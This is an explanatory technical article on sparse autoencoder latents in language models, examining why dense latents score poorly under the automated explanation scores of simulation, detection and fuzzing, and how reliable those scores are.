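# Dense sparse-autoencoder latents and automated explanation scores

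## Sparse autoencoder latents and how their explanations are scored

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector of numbers for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. In the small research model Pythia-70M, it has 512 entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe neurons as often polysemantic, meaning that they are active in several unrelated contexts. They suggest this may be because the model uses more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share them.

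A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network designed to undo this sharing. It rebuilds the model's activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. The units that switch these vectors on and off are called latents, and many of them fire on something recognisable, such as apostrophes or legal terms. An SAE can have too many latents for people to read them all. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, for example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers therefore have one language model, the explainer, write a description of each latent, then test whether another, the scorer, can use the description to predict when the latent fires.

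Most latents fire on far fewer than one token in a thousand, but a few, called dense latents, fire on at least a tenth of all tokens. Descriptions of dense latents tend to score poorly. This could be because the latents have no describable meaning, or because the test was designed for latents that rarely fire.

### What an SAE computes

Write x for the model's activation vector on one token, with n entries, and let the SAE have M latents, where M is much larger than n. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the standard form:

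$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc is the encoder vector of one latent. The SAE takes the dot product of that vector with x and adds a bias to get the latent's pre-activation. The function σ then turns this into the latent's activation f_i(x), which is zero or positive. The second line is the decoder. Column i of W_dec is the decoder vector d_i, and the reconstruction is a constant plus the sum of f_i(x)·d_i over all latents, so a latent with zero activation adds nothing.

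Three choices of σ are common:

- ReLU keeps a positive pre-activation and replaces a negative one with zero.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold θ, passes a pre-activation above θ unchanged and sets everything below it to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, usually with a penalty on activity. In ReLU SAEs, the penalty is generally proportional to the summed size of the activations, which also shrinks them. In the JumpReLU SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the penalty is a fixed amount for each active latent. TopK SAEs need no penalty, since k already fixes how many latents may fire. Fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction. The loss does not measure whether a person could describe the latents, but researchers hope that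 sparsity will produce latents that a person could describe, and it often does.

### Latents, directions and what the model represents

A latent is a unit of the SAE, made up of an encoder vector, a rule for when it fires, and a decoder vector d_i. The decoder vector points along a direction, which is a line in activation space. On every token, the activation vector x has a projection onto that direction, (x·d_i)/‖d_i‖, whether or not the latent fires. This projection can be large, small or negative. The encoder and σ, however, set the latent's activation to zero on almost every token.

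Latents with the same direction can fire on very different shares of tokens, depending on where the SAE sets the threshold for firing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case in which a latent's pre-activation is high when a feature of the text is present, and low but not always negative when it is absent. A ReLU latent then fires on many tokens where the feature is absent. Lowering its bias removes these false activations but makes the latent understate the feature where it is present. A JumpReLU latent can instead have its threshold between the high and low pre-activations. With TopK, whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents, since even one with a fairly high pre-activation stays silent when k others have larger ones.

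The model's own features are a third matter, and nobody observes them directly. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth" vectors g_j, and hope that training will give the SAE a dictionary vector close to each g_j. Papers often blur the distinction by using "feature" for both the model's hidden variables and the SAE's units. A dense latent might match something that the model represents on most tokens, or it might equally be a by-product of how the SAE divided up the activation space.

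### Activation density and L0

The activation density of a latent, also called its firing frequency, is the share of tokens on which it is non-zero. Over T tokens,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if latent i fires on token t and 0 if it does not. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. To compute it, count the active latents on each token and average over tokens; the order of the two sums makes no difference, so

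$$L_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

L0 is therefore the sum of the latents' densities. An SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50 has a mean density of 50/131,072, about 0.04% or one token in 2,600. Many latents are rarer. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents, lists one for words such as "detect" and "detector" with a density of 0.008%, or one token in 12,500.

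The identity also limits how many latents can be dense. In the same SAE, one latent with a density of 0.1 contributes as much to the L0 as 262 average ones. No more than 500 latents could reach 0.1, since 500 of them would account for the entire L0 of 50 and the other 130,000 could never fire. Dense latents must therefore be a small minority, and a random sample of a few hundred latents used to test a scoring method will contain hardly any.

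### From activations to a description

Researchers first scored descriptions for neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe what a neuron in GPT-2 responded to, then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. OpenAI released the results for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 had a description scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE latents, which scored higher than neurons, although the advantage shrank towards the last layers of the model they studied.

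The pipeline in general use today comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that released a first version in July 2024. The post *Automating interpretability with agents* calls EleutherAI's library, Delphi, the current standard for labelling latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) described the full procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and tested it mainly on SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

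Paulo and colleagues first ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text, in sequences of 256 tokens, and stored every non-zero activation. A latent of average density fires nearly 4,000 times in a sample of that size, but in the SAEs with 131,072 latents, about 30% fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired. This is partly due to the short sequences and the choice of text. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, the two figures fell to 15% and 1%.

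The explainer, by default Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then receives 40 excerpts, or windows, of 32 tokens each. All are activating windows, which means the latent fires somewhere in each one. The prompt puts the firing tokens between double angle brackets, lists their activation strengths after the excerpt, and instructs the explainer to give one concise description of what the examples have in common, not a list of alternatives. The prompt includes no windows in which the latent is inactive, so the explainer has to infer where the pattern stops without counterexamples. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation of the current library, describes an optional prompt that addresses this by adding non-activating windows chosen for their resemblance to the activating ones.

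Paulo and colleagues found that scores rose slightly as the number of example windows increased from 10 to 20 to 40, then levelled off at about 40. The choice of examples matters more than the number. Descriptions based only on a latent's strongest activations tend to be clear but too narrow, while those based on the whole range can be vague. For example, one latent fires on words like "buffer". From its strongest examples, the explainer described buffers as things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, two of the scores explained below. Examples from the whole range showed that the latent also fires on "buff" and "Buffy", and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. For a latent for food and leftovers, the strongest examples worked better. They produced an accurate description that scored 0.89 on both measures, while examples from the whole range produced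 a paragraph about prepositions and possession that scored little better than chance. On average, sampling from the whole range scores a few points higher. Window length made little difference to average scores, though Paulo and colleagues expected the pipeline to miss latents that depend on longer stretches of text.

In the last step, the test, the scorer receives 100 activating and 100 non-activating windows for each latent. The pipeline sorts the activating windows by how strongly the latent fires, divides them into ten equal groups and takes ten windows from each. The non-activating windows are a random sample of text in which the latent stays at zero. The scorer's task for each window depends on which score is being computed.

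### Simulation

Simulation is the original test of Bills and colleagues. The scorer reads the description and a text, and predicts for every token how strongly the latent fires, on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s_t and the true activations a_t:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

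The correlation r is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0, the chance level, for an unrelated one. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the units do not matter.

The scorer's prompts for the other two tests include an example that can illustrate all three. The latent is described as "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", and one of its windows mentions the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski. Suppose that in a ten-token stretch of that window, the latent's activation is 6 on "tight", 9 on "end" and 0 on the other eight tokens. A scorer that predicts 8 on both words and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of 0.98. If it also predicts 8 on "Patriots" and the player's surname because they relate to football, the correlation drops to 0.60. If it predicts 8 on only those two, the correlation is −0.24. To do well on simulation, the scorer has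 to find the right tokens as well as the right subject.

The weak point of this scoring method is the choice of text. A rare latent is inactive in nearly all random text, which leaves too little activity to compute a useful correlation. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random windows and those with the highest activations, according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). Paulo and colleagues say that work on SAEs usually takes both halves of the mixture from text on which the latent fires. They object that this doesn't test whether the description also wrongly covers text on which the latent doesn't fire.

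The standard example of this objection, cited by Gao and colleagues, is a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" earns a high simulation score because, in the tested windows, "stop" nearly always coincides with firing. The description has high recall, since it covers the cases where the unit fires, but low precision, since it also covers many where the unit does not. Simulation scores depend far more on recall than on precision.

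### Detection

Detection asks an easier question of more text. The scorer gets the description and five shuffled windows at a time, and answers 1 or 0 for each: does the latent fire anywhere in this window? It need not say where. The detection score is the share of right answers, with both kinds of window given equal weight:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

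P and N are the numbers of activating and non-activating windows, and TP and TN are how many of each the scorer classifies correctly. With 100 of each, the score equals ordinary accuracy. Chance is 0.5, which is also the score for always answering yes or always answering no. Some groups instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating window above a random non-activating one. Chance is also 0.5 for AUC.

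In the football example, the scorer is given the Gronkowski window, a window on names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, one about a defensive end at Louisiana State University, one on rules for advertising, and one that lists tackles and a guard. The model answer in the prompt is yes for the first and last and no for the rest. The no for the defensive end is odd, since defensive end is a football position too and the window listing tackles gets a yes. A one-line description leaves some cases ambiguous even for a latent this tidy.

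Paulo and colleagues justify detection on the grounds that an explanation should work as a binary classifier, separating text that activates the latent from text that does not. They argue that SAE latents are so sparse that a yes-or-no rule could account for most of the variation in their activations. The rule predicts the latent's average non-zero activation wherever the latent should fire and zero everywhere else.

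The claim is easy to check. Let the latent have density p, and when it fires let its activation have mean μ and standard deviation s. The total variance of the activation is then

$$p\,s^2 + p(1-p)\,\mu^2$$

and a perfect yes-or-no rule captures the second term. Its share of the total is (1−p)μ²/[(1−p)μ² + s²], which for a very small p is close to μ²/(μ² + s²). If activations typically vary by half their mean, a perfect rule captures 80% of the variance. If they vary by as much as their mean, it captures half. "Most" is thus a fair word for a latent whose non-zero activations stay reasonably close together. But the factor (1−p) is harmless only because p is tiny.

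Paulo and colleagues also note that activating windows make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for each latent, so a test that uses only those windows misses nearly all the text where a description could be wrong. Detection includes non-activating windows, so it measures precision as well as recall.

Detection does not measure precision well when the non-activating windows are random. A random window rarely contains the word "stop", so a description that wrongly covers every "stop" will almost never be tested on a counterexample. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that, with random windows, detection cannot distinguish a latent that fires on a word in one context from one that fires on it everywhere. The current Delphi library can search for non-activating windows that are similar in meaning to the activating ones, but the user has to switch this on.

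### Fuzzing

Fuzzing, named after the practice of testing software with deliberately corrupted input, tests a description at the level of individual tokens without asking the scorer for a prediction on each one. The scorer sees a window of text with some tokens between angle brackets and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Under the prompt, an example counts as correct only if every marked token fits.

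Half of the examples are activating windows with marks on the tokens where the latent fires. In the current version, as Neuronpedia describes it, the other half are non-activating windows where the pipeline marks random tokens in the same proportion as in the activating windows. The score uses the same formula as detection and has the same chance level of 0.5.

For the football latent, a window with marks on "tight end" is correct, and so is the one with marks on "line", "tackle" and "guard". A window about line coaches with marks on "about" and "men" is wrong, as is the Louisiana State window with marks on "defensive" and "to the".

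EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing, from July 2024, was harder because it placed the wrong marks inside activating windows, on tokens where the latent was inactive. The scorer therefore couldn't use the subject of the text to spot them. EleutherAI reported that the scorer, Llama 3 70B, "utterly fails" to spot these wrong marks, and suggested that the task might be too difficult. The library still offers this version as an option. In the default version, a scorer can often reject a wrong example from the subject of the text alone, which makes fuzzing closer to detection than its definition implies.

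The three scores can differ widely for the same latent. Paulo and colleagues describe one that fires on "is" in phrases like "this is needed because". The explainer described it as verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal prose. That description scores 0.90 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. When the word was marked, the scorer matched it to the description. Without the mark, it missed windows where the latent fired and accepted others where it did not. Paulo and colleagues expect this pattern when a description names the right tokens but not their context, especially if the tokens are common. Another latent fires on parts of web addresses that contain query parameters. It scores 0.97 in fuzzing, because telling a marked link from marked ordinary words is easy, but only 0.19 in simulation, where the scorer has to work out which parts of the address activate the latent.

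Paulo and colleagues also propose intervention scoring, which tests a description against how altering the latent changes the model's output. Detection and fuzzing became the usual choice largely because they are cheap. With Llama 70B as scorer and 100 windows per latent, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents costs $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation.

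### How to read a score

The numbers below, from Paulo and colleagues, are medians over Gemma 2 9B latents that Llama 70B described. In the random-description column, the scorer used a description unrelated to the latent.

| Score | What the scorer decides | Chance | Random description | Actual description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the latent fires on each token | 0 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
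| Detection | Whether the latent fires anywhere in the window | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the right ones | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The medians match theory, but the scores vary widely, with half of the random descriptions scoring between 0.45 and 0.58 in detection. Guessing by coin toss on 200 windows would give a score between about 0.48 and 0.52 half the time, so some random descriptions must fit the wrong latent by accident, probably because they are vague. A detection score of 0.57 for a single latent is therefore weak evidence that its description captures anything.

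Chance is also an easy baseline to beat. Paulo and colleagues ran the pipeline on an SAE with random weights and got 0.54 in detection and 0.55 in fuzzing, slightly above the scores for random descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a tougher comparison, in which latents from SAEs trained on a transformer with random parameters could reach scores "surprisingly similar" to those from a fully trained model. This transformer has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the input token, and a latent that follows a particular token is easy to describe. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe when a latent fires, but not that the model has learned the thing described.

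Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgement. People rated how well a description fitted a text on a four-point scale, from "not related" to a full account of which tokens were active. They rated 700 texts across 81 descriptions, with at least five texts for each description. The rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two methods that need less compute had lower correlations, with 0.32 for one based on text embeddings and 0.34 for one based on how much a description helps a model predict the text.

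These figures are respectable but leave much unexplained. With only 81 descriptions, the margins of error are wide (roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for fuzzing and 0.4 to 0.7 for detection), so a larger study could easily rank the top three differently. The rating scale may also have favored fuzzing, since the top rating concerns the activation of tokens, which is what fuzzing tests. A random sample of 81 latents would most likely include no dense ones, given how few an SAE can have.

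Descriptions written by people don't always score well either. In the tests of Paulo and colleagues, they scored 0.75 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, about the same as those by Llama 70B. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that descriptions by interpretability researchers scored 58%, against 84% for Delphi's. The researchers could try their own prompts and steer the model by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to its activations while it generated text. The post presents this result as weak evidence that the quality of the latents limits the scores. Or the researchers may have scored lower because people who experiment on a latent describe what it does, while the test only measures how well a description predicts where it fires.

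*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeatable the scores are by rescoring the same latents in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the description. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. Detection was the most stable score, while fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even though it ranked first in the comparison with human ratings. But detection was also unreliable for individual latents. When only the draw of examples changed, stable differences between latents accounted for 18% of the variance in detection scores on Pythia-160M and 7% on Apertus-8B. Averages were much more stable. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different text collections. A gap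 between the average scores of dense and sparse latents can therefore be reliable even where the score of any one dense latent is mostly noise.

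## What has been measured about the scores of dense latents

Researchers have said since mid-2024 that dense latents are harder to interpret than rare ones, mostly without publishing scores to support this. The earliest report is in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates June 2024*, a collection of results presented as preliminary, where Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly compared standard SAEs with two newer designs, TopK and Gated. (A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.) According to a summary by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, TopK SAEs had more high-frequency latents than Gated ones, and these latents tended to be less interpretable when sparsity was low, meaning that many latents were active on each token.

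Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted the dense latents in JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs that they trained on layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents, and densities were measured over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At an L0 of about 70, the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had a small, separate cluster of very frequent latents. The Gated SAEs lacked this cluster but had extra latents with densities between 1% and 10%. The share of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens was below 0.06% even in the SAEs with the highest L0, and close to zero in the sparsest SAEs.

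The same paper's introduction states that the frequent JumpReLU latents tend to be less interpretable, and that interpretability improves as the SAE becomes sparser. The paper gives no scores by density, and its two interpretability studies were poorly suited to producing them. In the first, five people rated 405 latents, five from each of 81 SAEs. If 0.06% of latents are dense, the expected number of dense latents in that sample is 0.24. In the second, Google's Gemini Flash described and simulated 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. At the same rate, the expected number of dense latents is less than one per SAE. Gemini Flash also made its predictions on the same sequences it had used to write the descriptions, so this study did not test the descriptions on new text. Both studies' finding that the three types of SAE are about equally interpretable applies to ordinary latents.

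L0 is also a confounder, because dense latents are most common in SAEs with a high L0, and the other latents in those SAEs may be harder to describe too. Separating the effect of density from that of L0 requires comparing frequent and rare latents within the same SAE.

### DeepMind's comparison within one SAE

In research notes published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They grouped each SAE's latents by how often they activated and averaged the explanation scores in each group. The average score fell as frequency rose at every sparsity level, both for standard JumpReLU SAEs and for a variant trained with an extra penalty on frequent latents.

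Their score differs from both standard detection and simulation. The explainer receives a latent's strongest examples, examples from each part of its activation range and some random text where it is inactive. The scorer then receives unlabelled sequences, only some of which activate the latent. For each sequence, it makes a single estimate of the latent's highest activation, on a coarse scale. The latent's score is the Spearman correlation (an ordinary correlation computed on ranks) between these estimates and the true values.

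Suppose the true activation levels in six sequences are 0, 0, 0, 3, 6 and 9. A scorer that can identify which sequences are active, but not how strongly, might answer 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5. The rank correlation is 0.93 when tied values share their average rank. In this example, most of the credit comes from telling active sequences from silent ones, as in detection, and the rest comes from ranking the active ones correctly. Attributing the activation to the wrong word in the right sequence doesn't lower this score, but it would lower a simulation score.

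The trend is good evidence that frequent latents score worse than rare ones, but weaker evidence about dense latents specifically. In an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50, the most frequent 1% of latents, about 1,300 of them, cannot have a mean density above 4%, because their activations alone would exceed the L0. A trend across frequency groups therefore mostly reflects differences between rare latents and less rare ones. It could steepen or flatten above a density of 10% without much effect on the group averages. Smith and colleagues write that latents firing on many tokens "often seem uninterpretable", but this is a general observation, and they give no score for it.

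They also note that some latents were both frequent and interpretable at all sparsity levels, but they say this only of the variant with the extra penalty. They had tuned that penalty to suppress latents firing on more than about 10% of tokens, and it largely worked, so the frequent latents that remained, which would otherwise be an important exception, may not have been dense by the usual definition.

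### Uniform and frequency-weighted averages

If dense latents do score badly, the usual way of reporting results would hide it. Most studies give a uniform average, in which every latent counts equally. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires. With s_i for the score of latent i and p_i for its density, the two are

$$\bar{s}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i \qquad\qquad \bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i s_i$$

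The uniform average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the dictionary. The weighted average is the expected score of the latent behind a randomly chosen firing in a body of text, so it is closer to the average score someone would see if they ran a sentence through the SAE and looked up the latents that fired.

Smith and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case to show how far apart the two can be. An SAE has M latents for a model whose activation vector has N entries, where M is much larger than N. Of these latents, M − N each fire on one particular bigram (a pair of adjacent tokens), which makes them trivial to describe. The remaining N latents, which need not mean anything, reconstruct everything else. They can always do this because N independent directions are enough to reach any point in an N-dimensional space.

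An SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 entries, would have 127,488 bigram latents. If these score 0.95 each and the 3,584 others score 0.5, the chance level in detection, the uniform average is 0.94, which looks excellent. But each token completes only one bigram, so at most one bigram latent fires on it, while all 3,584 of the others may fire. The weighted average is therefore 0.50. The problem would be obvious in this SAE because its L0 would be over 3,500, but a real SAE can have a milder form of it.

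The ceiling of 0.06% found by Rajamanoharan and colleagues amounts to fewer than 79 latents out of 131,072. If an SAE had 79 dense latents, each with a density of 0.2, and an L0 of 50, then about 16 (79 × 0.2) of the 50 latents active on an average token would be dense. If the dense latents scored 0.5 and all the others scored 0.75, the dense latents would lower the uniform average by 0.00015, which is too little to notice, but they would lower the weighted average from 0.75 to 0.67. This is probably towards the upper end of the effect, because the ceiling comes from the SAEs with the highest L0. At an L0 of 100, the same 79 latents would account for 16% of the activity, and the weighted average would be 0.71.

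This also explains an apparent disagreement about how common dense latents are. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) write in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that SAEs have "a substantial fraction" of them, firing on 10% to 50% of tokens, and that they are challenging to interpret from their activation patterns alone. "Substantial" is a fair description of their share of the latents active on a given token, although they are a tiny fraction of all the latents in a wide SAE.

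DeepMind's results depended on the choice of average. Smith and colleagues found no clear pattern in the uniform averages, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher. In the weighted averages, nearly all the SAEs scored lower at larger L0. The uniform average should also have fallen if every latent had become harder to describe, so the decline was probably concentrated in the latents that fire often. The exception was the variant with the extra penalty, whose weighted average rose beyond a certain L0. Its developers say they have no good explanation for this.

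A weighted average needs a different sample, however. With the numbers above, a uniform random sample of 1,000 latents would contain 0.6 dense ones on average. If it contained exactly one, that latent would carry about 43% of the total weight, and if it contained none, the estimate would miss a third of the SAE's activity. Scoring every dense latent would be better, as would drawing latents with probability proportional to their density. The weights also depend on the text used to measure density, so a latent that responds to chat formatting counts for more when the densities come from chat data.

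### Standard scores by density

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report detection, fuzzing or simulation scores broken down by activation density, though three come close.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used detection and fuzzing on transcoders for the small language model SmolLM2-135M. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. In the binary version tested, each latent is either on or off, and the most frequent one fired on over half of all tokens. The study reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, along with frequency-adjusted versions because firing rates vary "across many orders of magnitude". This adjustment is the closest equivalent to DeepMind's weighting for the standard tests. But an adjusted overall score can't show how a latent that fires on half of all tokens scores compared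 with one that fires on a thousandth.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores latents without using a description. A language model sees five excerpts and has to pick out the "intruder", which does not activate the latent and is drawn from text that activates other latents. This test would be useful for dense latents because it separates cases where the examples have nothing in common from cases where the explainer failed to describe what they share. However, the study, which also uses SmolLM2-135M, breaks its results down by how strongly the latent fires, not by how often.

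*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links intruder scores to frequency, but in a model of biological molecules. Chance in its test is 0.20, and a latent must score at least 0.5 to count as interpretable. An early comparison used latents from a high-frequency band, "where almost no latent is crisply interpretable", so the researchers moved their main survey to latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. This suited their aim of testing whether stable latents are more interpretable, but it excluded the most frequent latents. The remark about the high-frequency band agrees with DeepMind's trend, but it is weak evidence about language models, and a high-frequency band in one SAE need not correspond to a density above 0.1 in another.

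### How repeatable the scores are

Any study that did score dense latents would have to deal with noise, and the best measurements of it come from van der Ben and colleagues. They aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment, from SAEs with 160 latents active per token, and drew text from pools of 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

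The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. The rest is variance in one latent's score when the researcher changes something that should not matter. An ICC of 1 means every latent keeps its score, and an ICC near 0 means the differences between latents are noise. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC under 0.5 is poor.

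| What changes | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Random draw of examples | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Text collection | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Text collection | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Explainer | Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Explainer | Apertus-8B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
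| Wording of the description | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Wording of the description | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly change when someone rewords the description but keeps the same test examples. So the scorer is fairly consistent on these two tests, and most of the noise comes from which examples are sampled. Fuzzing is the only one of the three tests whose scores change a lot with rewording. It does better than the other two when only the sampled examples change, although its ICC is still poor.

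The effect of changing the text collection is harder to interpret, because a latent for legal terms may deserve a different score on computer code than on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that such differences can't fully explain the disagreement, since scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which they treat as similar general collections. The ten latents with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 only 0.68 times as much as chance would predict.

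Different random draws from the same collection had a similar effect on rankings. For both simulation and detection, the ten or twenty best latents in one draw did not reliably overlap with the best in the next. This is a reason for caution about DeepMind's frequent but interpretable latents, because a few of many noisy scores will be high by luck. The evidence would be stronger if the same latents scored well again on fresh examples. This test did not include DeepMind's rank correlation, which may be more or less repeatable than the scores tested.

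Averaging over several draws helps. If one draw has reliability ρ, the average of n independent draws has reliability

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Reaching 0.75, the conventional threshold for good reliability, takes about 14 draws with the detection figure for Pythia-160M (0.18) and about 40 with the figure for Apertus-8B (0.07).

These figures pool all the latents in each sample, and the figures for dense latents alone could be higher or lower. A rare latent may have too few activating examples to test properly. Van der Ben and colleagues lost 51% of their Apertus-8B latents when they required exactly ten activating examples. A dense latent always has enough examples, but they may be so varied that two draws of ten have little in common.

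Comparing group averages takes far fewer draws. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 79 dense latents has a standard error of 0.017, so even a single draw would be enough to show a gap of 0.05 between dense and sparse latents. Both groups would need to be scored on the same text, especially in simulation, where the mean score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four text collections. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection, scoring all 79 dense latents would cost about 46 cents for one draw and about $6.50 for 14, plus the cost of writing the descriptions.

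## How the protocols treat a latent that fires often

Scoring every dense latent would take little compute, but the results would be hard to interpret. Paulo and colleagues note that most SAE latents are active in less than 0.1% of their data, and detection, fuzzing and simulation all work best on latents that fire this rarely. A dense latent can score badly on any of them for reasons unrelated to whether it has a describable meaning. Some of these effects reduce a perfect description's score to chance, while others lower it by only a few hundredths.

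### Too few silent windows

Detection compares windows where the latent fires with windows where it doesn't, so it needs text in which the latent stays silent throughout. Suppose a latent fires on each token with probability p, whatever it did on the tokens before. The probability that a window of w tokens is silent is then

$$q = (1-p)^w$$

With the usual 32 tokens, q is 97% at a density of 0.001, 72% at 0.01, and 3.4% at 0.1, where latents start to count as dense.

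Few latents fire this independently. A latent for a common type of word may come close, but one that follows the subject of a text could stay on for a whole paragraph. To allow for this, let the latent stay on for L tokens on average each time it starts to fire. Over a long text it switches on as often as it switches off. It switches off after a share p/L of all tokens, so the probability of switching on after a silent token must be p/((1−p)L). A window is silent if its first token is silent and the latent doesn't switch on during the other w − 1:

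$$q = (1-p)\left(1-\frac{p}{(1-p)L}\right)^{w-1}$$

The table gives the share of silent 32-token windows.

| Density | Independent firing | Runs of 10 tokens | Runs of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 64% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 0.08% | 36% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 0.001% | 18% | 61% |
| 0.5 | practically 0 | 1.9% | 37% |

The number of windows in which a latent never fires depends on the length of its firing runs as much as on its density. A latent that fires on half of all tokens, in runs of 100, has far more such windows than one that fires independently on a tenth of all tokens.

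The 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used make 312,500 windows. If a latent fired independently on each token, about 10,700 of these windows would be silent at a density of 0.1, 250 at 0.2 and three at 0.3. Their detection test uses 100 silent windows, so there would be too few above a density of about 0.22. If the latent fired in runs of ten tokens, more than 5,000 silent windows would remain even at a density of 0.5. Silent windows would therefore run short only for very dense latents whose firings are scattered.

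The few windows in which a latent doesn't fire can also contain unusual text. If the latent fires on short common words such as "of" and "to", a 32-token window where it doesn't fire is more likely to come from a table, a list of names or computer code than from prose. A scorer might then do well with a description as loose as "ordinary prose", so a shortage of non-firing windows can raise a score as well as lower it.

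### How scoring software picks non-activating windows

The worst case is software that takes random windows and labels them non-activating without checking. A share 1 − q of the labels is then wrong. Given a perfect description, the scorer correctly says yes to the mislabelled windows, and the test counts each yes as a mistake. The perfect description therefore gets a detection score of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+q)$$

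If the latent fires independently on each token, this value is 0.86 at a density of 0.01, 0.52 at 0.1 and 0.50 at 0.2. If it fires in runs of 100 tokens, the value is still 0.87 at a density of 0.2.

A less accurate description can score higher than the true one. Suppose the test's activating windows are those where the latent fires most strongly, and the description covers only the strongest 1% of windows. The scorer accepts all the activating windows and rejects 99% of the random ones, which gives a score of 0.995. The true description would score 0.50 on the same test if the latent fired independently at a density of 0.2.

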